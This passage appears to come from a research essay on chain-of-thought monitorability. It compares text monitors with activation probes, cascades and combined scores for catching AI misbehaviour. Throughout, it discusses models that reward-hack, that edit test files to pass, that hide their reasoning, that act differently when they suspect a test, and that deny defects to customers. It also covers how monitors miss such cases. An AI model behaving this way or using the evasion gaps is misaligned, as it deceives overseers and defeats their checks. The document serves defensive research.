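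Better text prediction is one of developers' main goals, so they can't easily avoid making models better at unwritten reasoning. draganover (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that all leading developers should publish how the two abilities are related in their models, as OpenAI has done.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sees a similar trend in its tests of models before release. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. One test looks for the hardest mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out its working, measured by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news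 report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). No model tested earlier had exceeded about 6 minutes.

An outside estimate based on a broader set of tasks is close to this. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the figure between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly everything in the test set. The same researchers had used data up to April 2026 to forecast that models would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

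These figures measure what a model can do when it has to work without writing, not whether it leaves out its reasoning when it is free to write. They still suggest that a model like Astra could work out more complicated triggers, such as scattered clues that its task is a test, without writing anything down.

### Rewarding traces that reveal the output

Developers have mostly tried to protect traces by not grading them in training, since a model might learn to write traces that merely look good. *Monitorability Is Trainable* instead proposes rewarding a trace for being informative about the output that follows. The method uses no monitor and no labels for good and bad behaviour, so the model gets no feedback about what a particular monitor would flag.

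For each prompt, the model writes n traces, each followed by an output. The reward for trace i is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log\frac{P_{ii}}{\text{average of } P_{i1}, \dots, P_{in}}$$

Here P_ik is the probability the model assigns to output i after trace k, and |o_i| is the length of output i. The reward is high when the output is much more likely after its own trace than after the other traces.

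Suppose a coding agent writes four traces, and the output that follows one of them edits the test file. That output has probability 0.8 after its own trace, which sets out the plan, and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the reward is log(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If all four traces were vague and the output was equally likely after each, the reward would be zero.

Two additions make the method safer. The reward stops increasing once a trace is more informative than about three quarters of those in its group, so training concentrates on the less informative ones. A penalty also discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given trace. Without this penalty, the model could raise its reward by giving phrases meanings that no outside reader would understand.

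The researchers tried the method on three models whose traces had become less informative. The first was gpt-oss-120b after training that rewarded short traces. On difficult science questions, a judge's rating of its traces had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Training with the method recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, it recovered only 24%.

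The second was a small coding model that cheated on its tests and didn't reveal it in its traces. Training reduced cheating from 86.3% of attempts to 26.6%. The monitor's true-positive rate rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, while its false-positive rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. By these figures, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of attempts to about 17%, mostly because the model cheated less. The monitor still missed well over half of the remaining cheating.

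The results were better for a customer-service model that had learned to deny product defects. After the training, it denied them in 24.5% of the relevant conversations, down from 55.6%, and the monitor's true-positive rate rose from 39.5% to 93.1%.

The method also helped a reasoning model whose traces nobody had made worse. On three safety benchmarks, a monitor read part of a trace and predicted whether the final response would be safe. The training raised the monitor's balanced accuracy from 64–68% to 70–75%, while the traces became slightly shorter. Rewarding the model only for writing more lowered the monitor's accuracy. Longer traces may be easier to monitor in OpenAI's suite because they contain more of the reasoning, but padding evidently doesn't help.

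The results are encouraging, but it's unclear whether the gains persist after further training. The researchers also haven't yet extended the method to agents that take many steps, where monitoring matters most.

The method has a more basic limit when applied to self-correction. It rewards text that helps predict the output, and the reason for a change of mind may add very little. Once the coding agent has written "Wait, better to fix the function", anyone can predict that it will fix the function. Adding "because this looks like a test" would make the output hardly any easier to predict, so the reward would hardly change. A model could therefore get a nearly perfect score without ever writing down why it changed its mind.

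### When the missing reason matters

Most of these tests check whether misbehaviour is visible. Those that examine causes, such as the intervention tests, look at what influenced the final answer. The tests seldom examine why a model changed course partway through.

Often nobody needs to know what prompted a self-correction. In the invented trace about the 17 boxes, the customer's bill is 408 dollars regardless of what prompted the "Wait", and a monitor can confirm that total by multiplying. Omitting the cause of the "Wait", like omitting the step 2 × 2 = 4, makes the trace less faithful but no harder to monitor.

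Suppose the coding agent that considers editing the test file decides against it because it suspects it is being tested. It edits the file in 5% of runs in the developer's trials, but in 30% of runs in ordinary use, where nothing suggests a test. The traces from the other trial runs each show an agent that thought of a shortcut and rejected it. A monitor would be right to pass all of those traces, yet the developer would still release an agent that cheats six times as often as it did in the trials.

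An evaluator can check the arithmetic without the model, but a good decision made when the model suspects a test doesn't show what it will do when it suspects nothing. 凤凰网 reports that AISI found models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. Traces sometimes show that a model thinks it is in a test, which Guan and colleagues count among the benefits of reading them. But a trace without such a remark is weak evidence that the model suspected nothing.

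OpenAI's intervention tests could be adapted to this case, but the obvious version wouldn't work very well. A researcher might add signs of a test to some prompts and ask a monitor whether the signs influenced the agent. At the rates above, the agent leaves the file alone in 70% of runs without the signs and 95% of runs with them. The signs must therefore account for at least 0.25/0.95, or 26%, of the runs in which the agent sees them and leaves the file alone. A monitor could get a perfect score for sensitivity by flagging about a quarter of these runs, and nobody could tell whether it had flagged the right ones. Guan and colleagues recommend studying behaviour that is rare without the intervention, but good behaviour is usually not rare.

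It would be better to test the reversal itself. The researcher could take traces that stop just after "I could edit the test file so it passes" and have the agent continue each one many times, with and without the signs of a test in the prompt. If the agent dropped the plan in 90% of runs with the signs and 20% without, the signs would account for at least 78% of the reversals that occurred when they were present. The monitor would then have a much clearer task, to tell from the rest of the trace that the suspicion of a test had changed the agent's mind. In the closest test in OpenAI's suite, the model is told that it won't be deployed if it shows advanced knowledge of dangerous subjects, but the test scores final answers, not reversals.

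A developer can also ask the agent directly. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", and this made them easier to monitor. Most of the benefit came from the chain of thought the follow-up questions produced, and the answers alone helped less. But an agent asked why it dropped a plan may simply give a reason like "fixing the function is the better solution", which is plausible whether or not it was the cause. Repeating the run without the signs that it is a test is a more reliable check. Developers can use a monitor that reads only text to find which runs to repeat, provided that the agent wrote down the plan before dropping it.

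## Adding activation signals to a text monitor

If an agent never writes down the plan it drops, a text monitor may have nothing to flag, but the developer still has the activations, which the network computes anyway. A probe on those activations takes very little compute to run, but is worth adding only if it catches cases that the text monitor misses.

### How much a second monitor can add

Suppose the text monitor detects a share T of the real cases, and the probe catches a share p of the cases the text monitor misses. If an alarm from either one counts, the pair detects

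$$T + (1-T)\,p$$

With T at 80%, a p of 60% raises detection to 92%, but a p of 10% raises it only to 82%.

The probe's overall detection rate does not reveal p. Say the probe also detects 80% of cases. If these are the same cases that the text monitor detects, p is zero and the pair stays at 80%. If the two monitors' misses are independent, p is 80% and the pair reaches 96%. In general, when a probe detects a share P of all cases, p can lie anywhere in this range:

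$$\max\!\Big(0, \frac{P-T}{1-T}\Big) \;\le\; p \;\le\; \min\!\Big(1, \frac{P}{1-T}\Big)$$

A probe that detects only 20% of cases could therefore catch every case this text monitor misses, while one that detects 80% could catch none of them. AUROC is no better a guide to p, because it doesn't show which cases a monitor misses.

Adding the probe also adds false alarms. If the text monitor flags 1% of harmless runs and the probe flags 1% of the rest, together they flag about 2%. As with the probes for upcoming backtracks, most alarms will be false if real cases are rare. The developer could instead lower the text monitor's threshold until it flags 2% of harmless runs by itself. If that raised its detection rate from 80% to 85%, the probe would be the better choice only if p were above 25%.

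Measuring p takes a lot of data. With T at 80%, 100 cases of misbehaviour include only 20 misses, and an estimate of 60% for p from 20 misses has a margin of error of about 21 points. With 500 cases, the margin falls to about 10 points. The researcher also needs a way to identify misbehaviour without reading the trace, as in OpenAI's outcome tests.

### Predicting unsafe answers

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave open reasoning models harmful requests, such as how to smuggle drugs across a border, and tried to predict from the trace whether the model would refuse or comply. Probes clearly outperformed text monitors. The text can be misleading, as in one example where the model wrote that the task was illegal and that it shouldn't respond, then gave the instructions anyway.

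The probe was a linear classifier on the last layer's hidden state at the end of a sentence. The table shows F1 scores for one 7-billion-parameter model. F1 combines precision and recall, and 100 is perfect:

| Benchmark | Probe | GPT-4.1-nano | Best other text classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StrongReject | 69.1 | 52.1 | 51.8 |
| SORRY-Bench | 71.1 | 50.9 | 52.0 |
| HarmBench | 73.7 | 55.0 | 65.0 |

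In a smaller test with 60 traces, a probe trained on 100 examples also did better than both GPT-4.1, which had the same examples in its prompt, and seven graduate students. The students who had studied the labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't. In interviews afterward, they seemed to have picked up on irrelevant cues such as trace length.

Several of the text classifiers were poorly suited to the task because they were trained to detect harmful content, which a trace can discuss at length before the model refuses. The probe's lead also depends on the measure. On one DeepSeek-distilled model, a harm classifier that read the trace paragraph by paragraph beat the probe by 61.1 to 54.2 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which covers all thresholds. On another, the two scored about the same. Part of the probe's advantage in F1 may therefore come from a better-placed threshold.

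Chan and colleagues also applied the probe to unfinished traces. Its F1 score rose steadily from about 50 before any reasoning to between 75 and 80 at the end. Random guessing scored 27 in the main test, so the request itself probably accounts for much of the early success. The part that the request doesn't explain could still be useful, because a monitor that flags a trace halfway through can stop the model before it writes the answer.

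*Monitorability Is Trainable* repeated this task with a stronger reader, a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. The probe led by 4 to 8 percentage points in balanced accuracy. After the training that rewards informative traces, both monitors improved, and the probe still led by 4 to 6 points.

None of these figures gives p. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) come closer in *Catching rationalization in the act*, because they tested monitors on traces that seem to omit the relevant fact. They gave three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions with a hint, and used keywords to exclude traces that mentioned the hint. When a model chose the hinted answer, the monitor had to determine whether it would have answered differently without the hint. A probe applied at the end of the trace did better than GPT-5-nano, which read the full trace. In a related test, a probe applied before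 the first word of reasoning did about as well as GPT-5-nano.

They also tried to recover the hinted option from the hidden states at different points in the trace. This worked well at the start and near the end, but hardly at all in the middle. A probe that checks only the middle could therefore miss an influence that it would have detected later.

This is good evidence that p can be well above zero when the trace leaves out an influence. But a text monitor wouldn't miss all of these traces, because a reader can sometimes infer the hint's influence from an odd argument. GPT-5-nano is also a small model, and a better reader would leave fewer cases for the probe to catch.

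### When the text gives the influence away

The value of a probe depends on the task. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compares monitors on mathematics and common-sense questions. The researchers trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter model to use hints that contained the correct answer. Some versions wrote out their reasoning, and others reasoned in a few vectors instead of words (latent reasoning). The researchers used the logit lens to convert these vectors into words and numbers that the text monitor could read.

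The table shows AUROCs for detecting that a hint had changed the answer. The text monitor is a language model trained on the same labels as the probe, which makes this a fairer comparison than one with a prompted reader. The latent figures are for a method called CODI:

| Reasoning and task | Text monitor | Probe | Text monitor, new data | Probe, new data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written, mathematics | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
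| Written, common sense | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Latent, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Latent, common sense | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

In mathematics, the text monitor does about as well as the probe because the written reasoning often reveals that the model used the hint. When the model relied on the hint, its answer contradicted its last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. For common-sense questions, the reasoning never mentioned the chosen option in 26% of hint-reliant cases and 7% of others. Such questions allow a plausible argument for almost any answer. Replacing the reasoning in the hint-reliant cases with reasoning from other questions, which forced a mismatch, raised the text monitor's AUROC from 0.68 to 0.82.

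A coding agent's explanation for dropping a plan is more like an answer to the common-sense questions. A reason such as "Better to fix the function" fits the decision whatever caused it, so a probe might add more there than in arithmetic. But the study used one very small model that the researchers had trained to rely on hints, and its probes were not always robust. With a second method of latent reasoning, the probe's AUROC on new common-sense questions was 0.53, barely above chance.

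### Whether the original activations matter

A probe can beat a text monitor because the activations hold information that is hard to get from the text, or because the probe was better trained. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* They attached a small trainable monitor to each of four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters. In the task, a user described a personal conflict and gave an opinion about who was in the wrong, and the monitor had to tell whether the model would have answered differently without that opinion.

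One version of the monitor used the hidden states from the original conversation. Others used the same model's hidden states as it processed an altered copy, such as the same words packed into a single message. A reader would get nearly the same information from an altered copy, but the model's computations on it differ from those that produced the answer.

The original states gave AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The best altered copies scored within 0.014 of the original states in every setting, including a second task in which a coding agent received a planted instruction to accept a software change. Paraphrasing the conversation lowered the AUROC more, to between 0.87 and 0.91. Most of the monitor's success therefore came from training a capable model that had read the exact text. This is consistent with the argument that the text determines the activations, and suggests a well-trained text monitor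 could match many of the probes described above.

The original states helped more on cases where rewording the question would have changed whether the user's opinion mattered. These are probably borderline cases, where small details of the computation affect the outcome. If text monitors also miss these cases, p could be substantial even though the overall gain is small. Oldfield and colleagues did not test this on reasoning traces, because they turned off the chain of thought.

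### Probes for reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting the way a task is graded instead of doing the task properly. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports it in 50% to 96% of runs by three open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agent benchmarks. The company's researchers compared activations on simple, artificial code examples to find a direction that accompanies reward hacking, and built probes to detect it. They report that the probes catch cases that language models miss when reading the chain of thought, and that the probes also work well on data outside their training set.

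If so, p is above zero for reward hacking, the kind of behaviour developers most want to catch. Two things make the result harder to interpret. First, the behaviours Goodfire describes range from copying memorized solutions to recognizing that a task is an evaluation, and an agent can recognize an evaluation without cheating on it. Second, where 96% of runs count as hacking, an alarm that always sounds is right 96% of the time, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate on honest runs.

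To show what the direction represents, Goodfire lists passages from the internet that activate it strongly. One explains how manufacturers can design computers to do well on speed tests and nothing else. Another describes a machine learning system that cheated by hiding information in an image. These passages suggest that the direction isn't limited to code, but they also show that text about cheating can activate it when nobody is cheating. The coding agent that considers editing the test file and decides against it might set off such a probe too.

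Goodfire argues that reading every transcript with a second language model is too slow and expensive, and that probes make monitoring entire training runs possible. The cost argument is sound because the activations already exist. But Goodfire advertises its product, Silico, alongside the research, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion. An independent test on new models, at a fixed false-alarm rate, would be better evidence than more examples from the company.

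### The gain at a fixed false-alarm rate

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) compared monitors that use visible information, activations or both, with each monitor's threshold set for the same false-alarm budget. This comparison is close to what a developer needs to know, because the combined monitor can't improve just by raising more alarms. The three tasks were recognizing high-stakes requests, predicting that a model would refuse a request, and predicting that an agent would obey an instruction planted in a tool's output.

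The last column of the table is calculated from Gao's detection rates. It shows how much of the gap between the text monitor and perfect detection the combined monitor closed. This is a net version of p, because the combined monitor can also lose cases that the text monitor caught:

| Task | Budget | Text | Activations | Both | Share of misses recovered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High stakes | 5% | 37.8% | 50.0% | 64.2% | 43% |
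| High stakes | 10% | 66.6% | 64.6% | 74.2% | 23% |
| Refusal | 5% | 61.3% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 27% |
| Refusal | 10% | 74.1% | 77.8% | 78.2% | 16% |
| Planted instruction | 5% | 5.3% | 5.3% | 2.6% | −3% |
| Planted instruction | 10% | 57.9% | 52.6% | 57.9% | 0% |

Adding activation signals helped most on high-stakes requests, where the text monitor used only the words in the request. The text monitor for refusals was stronger because it included forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model, and adding activations caught between a sixth and a quarter of the cases it missed. Activations added nothing on planted instructions, the task most like monitoring an agent for misbehaviour, but that test had only 38 positive cases, so it can't rule out a modest benefit.

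One probe on the planted-instruction task ranked individual runs well overall, with an AUROC of 0.92, but caught none of the 38 cases at the 5% budget because the highest-scoring harmless runs scored above the real cases. The thresholds were also unreliable. The two main monitors that used activations were set for a 10% false-alarm rate but flagged 19% to 20% of the harmless cases in the test.

A developer needs at least 59 independent harmless examples to set a threshold with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is within the 5% budget. With 58, there is still a 5.1% chance of seeing no alarms when the true rate is 5%. Gao had only 23 harmless examples for a fourth task and so could not set a threshold.

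False alarms also accumulate over a long task. If a monitor checks an agent at 10 points, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at each, it will stop about 40% of harmless tasks. With 20 checks, it will stop about 64%. An agent may revise its plan dozens of times in one task, so a probe that runs at every "Wait" needs an extremely low false-alarm rate or a rule that combines the scores before raising an alarm.

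### Ways to pair the monitors

The simplest design is to let either monitor raise the alarm. It suits a developer who can tolerate some false alarms, for instance because an alarm only leads to a second look. It will still miss a case that gets a middling score from both monitors.

A combined score can catch such a case. The developer adds the two scores, with weights learned from labelled data, and sets one threshold for the total. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, on attempts to extract dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from a model. A probe combined with a small text classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than two text classifiers combined. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the text classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores were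 with each other. A probe may therefore have a higher p than a second reader, at least for this kind of misuse. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights on the test data, which makes the combination look slightly better than it is, but roughly equal weights worked nearly as well.

The third design, a cascade, saves compute by screening everything with a lightweight probe and passing only suspicious cases to a slower, more compute-intensive monitor. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a linear probe on every layer takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, or some 21,000 times as many.

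A cascade doesn't necessarily improve detection. If the probe flags 95% of the real cases and the reader confirms 80% of those, the system detects 76%, which is less than a reader with 80% detection would catch alone. The reader doesn't check the cases the probe misses, and any case the reader rejects is lost even if the probe was right to flag it. Blending the two scores in the second stage can recover cases the reader would reject, but not those the probe misses.

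Anthropic's final system combines a probe with a text classifier. The probe checks every exchange with the model and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The final score gives the probe 55% of the weight and the classifier 45%. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries and used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run the earlier text classifier on everything. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts to break the system.

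Google has deployed probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) also tested a cascade with two thresholds. The probe classifies a case alone when its score is very low or very high, and a language model classifies the cases in between. Sending about 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than either monitor alone, though the margins of error were wide. This design avoids one weakness of the simpler cascade, in which the language model can override the probe even when the probe's score is extreme.

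Both companies' systems look for misuse by users, and neither study tested reasoning traces for misbehaviour by the model. The studies show that paired monitors can be cheap enough to run in a widely used product, but p has to be measured again for each new purpose. For reasoning traces, the best choice may depend on volume. A developer who already runs a text monitor on every trace can add a probe and a combined score at almost no extra cost. A developer with too many traces for that could use the probe to choose which ones to send to the text monitor, and add a random sample of the others to estimate what the probe misses.

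### Where probes can fail

Probes need access to activations, which usually only the developer has. An outside auditor could run the trace through an open model and train a probe on that model's hidden states. This worked fairly well in tests by Nikankin's and Zur's groups, and Oldfield and colleagues' results also suggest that much of the signal remains when the context changes. But a probe on another model's activations is a text monitor, so it can't detect anything specific to the original computation.

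Probes also need labeled examples. Chan and colleagues got useful results from as few as 50, and Goodfire started from artificial ones. Labeling the causes of self-corrections would take much more compute, because each label requires many repeated runs with and without the suspected cause.

A more serious problem is that probes can fail on data unlike their training data. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a simple linear probe missed 14% of attacks in short prompts but 99% of attacks buried in very long ones, because averaging over the whole prompt diluted the signal. A probe that used the highest average from any short window missed only 3% of the attacks in long prompts. The same problem is likely in reasoning traces, which can be very long, while a turn in the reasoning may take up only one sentence.

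The choice of test set can change the result. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on one set, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier. On a set by other authors, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. The probes flagged almost no ordinary instructions, but they flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. On distilled versions of the models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those requests. A threshold set before a model is updated may therefore no longer work afterward.

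The model's own behaviour can be a better signal than a probe. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026), activation monitors were almost perfect on familiar prompts. On reworded prompts, an activation monitor called Latent Guard caught 23% of the harmful ones, while the models' own refusals caught 32% at the same false-alarm rate. A probe for self-correction should at least beat the comparable behavioural signal, which would be whether the agent visibly hesitates or asks the user for confirmation.

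These failures are a reason to keep the text monitor, but they don't rule out adding a probe. Ferreira and colleagues' results show that text monitors also get worse on new data. Adding a probe makes monitoring more robust than either method alone if the two fail on different data, but it only gives false reassurance if they fail on the same data.

A probe's score also doesn't show what caused it. If the score for reward hacking jumps at "Wait, better to fix the function", the agent may be hiding something, or it may be recognizing that the plan it just rejected was a form of cheating. A person investigating the alarm would need the text to see what the agent was considering, and would probably need to repeat the run to find the cause. So a probe seems more useful for deciding which runs to investigate than for blocking actions by itself.

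Training could weaken the signal as well. If a developer penalizes a model whenever a probe fires, training may favour activations that the probe doesn't detect, while the misbehaviour continues. Ferreira and colleagues point to earlier work in which attacks designed to obscure activations defeated probes, and they chose a type of probe that had withstood them better. A developer can reduce the risk by keeping the probe's scores out of the reward and using its alarms to find flawed tasks that reward cheating. Goodfire suggests fixing such tasks before training continues. But if the developer keeps only the training runs with few alarms, that still selects for models whose misbehaviour the probe misses.

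*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), an AISI report, draws on interviews with 25 experts to examine how oversight of AI systems could weaken. It describes the chain of thought as currently the most informative signal for monitoring, though under pressure. It calls methods that read a model's internals a promising backstop, but not yet mature enough to make up for losses elsewhere. Simple probes have begun to enter production, while more advanced methods remain experimental. The comparisons above support this view. Probes often add something to a text monitor, but a developer who lost access to readable traces could not count on probes to replace them.

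### An untested detector for mismatches

The findings on self-correction suggest another way to combine the signals, though it isn't an established method. A monitor could compare a model's internal confidence with what the model does in the text and flag the places where the two don't match.

The proposed monitor would track a signal such as Jiang and colleagues' value axis, which tends to drop just before a "Wait". Let d be the size of the recent drop in confidence at some step, scaled from 0 to 1, and let r be 1 if the text revises the result or plan within the next few sentences and 0 if it doesn't. The mismatch score is

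$$m = d\,(1-r) + (1-d)\,r$$

If confidence drops sharply (d = 0.9) and the model then revises its work, the score is 0.1 and there is nothing to report. If the model doesn't revise after the same drop, the score is 0.9, and the network may have detected an error that the model never corrected in the text. The score is also 0.9 when the model revises a plan with hardly any drop (d = 0.1). In that case, something other than doubt about the plan may have caused the change.

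Suppose the coding agent writes "I could edit the test file so it passes. Wait, better to fix the function." If its confidence in the shortcut had collapsed, the agent may have concluded that the shortcut wouldn't work. If its confidence stayed high, the agent gave up a plan that it expected to succeed. It could have done so because it suspected a test or because it preferred honest work. The detector can't distinguish between these reasons, so it could only flag the run for the developer as worth repeating without the signs of a test.

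This approach is likely to run into several problems. Models often write "Wait" out of habit after correct results, so the monitor should count only revisions that change something. The internal circuit for backtracking seems to respond differently in different subjects, so one scale for d may not work everywhere. Subhnil and colleagues' probes were poor at finding the step that ruins a solution, so it is doubtful that a silent drop would identify that step. A confidence signal is also unlikely to register every reason a model changes course.

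The closest supporting evidence is Ferreira and colleagues' finding that answers based on a hint often contradict the written calculation. Flagging these contradictions would detect 79% of the mathematics cases with a 4% false alarm rate, which is about 0.76 on the score OpenAI uses for its outcome tests. For common-sense questions, the corresponding mismatch scores 0.24, no better than a coin flip. So a mismatch can be a strong signal where the correct continuation is clear, but useless where many continuations are plausible. However, the answer and the calculation are both visible in the text, so this finding doesn't show that looking for mismatches between text and activations would help.

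An experiment could test the two kinds of mismatch separately. To test silent drops, researchers would use mathematics traces in which software can locate the first error, and check whether confidence drops without a revision at errors that a trained text monitor misses. They would need to compare these drops with those at correct steps of similar difficulty, because confidence may fall whenever a problem gets hard.

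For revisions without a drop, they would use coding tasks with a tempting shortcut. As in the adapted version of OpenAI's intervention tests, they would continue each trace many times from the point where the shortcut has been written, with and without signs of a test. If the agent abandons the shortcut more than twice as often with the signs, the signs must have caused most of those reversals. If the two rates are equal, the signs probably caused few or none. They would train the monitors to distinguish these two types of trace, holding out whole tasks and whole types of test signs from training.

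The comparison should include a strong text monitor trained on the same labels, an ordinary probe trained on them, and the text monitor combined with the mismatch score. All would have the same limit on false alarms per task, and the main result would be the share of the text monitor's misses that each addition catches. The researchers should also run the detector with confidence signals taken from other traces at similar positions. If this scrambled version caught as many misses, the internal signal would add nothing, and the developer could count the written revisions instead.
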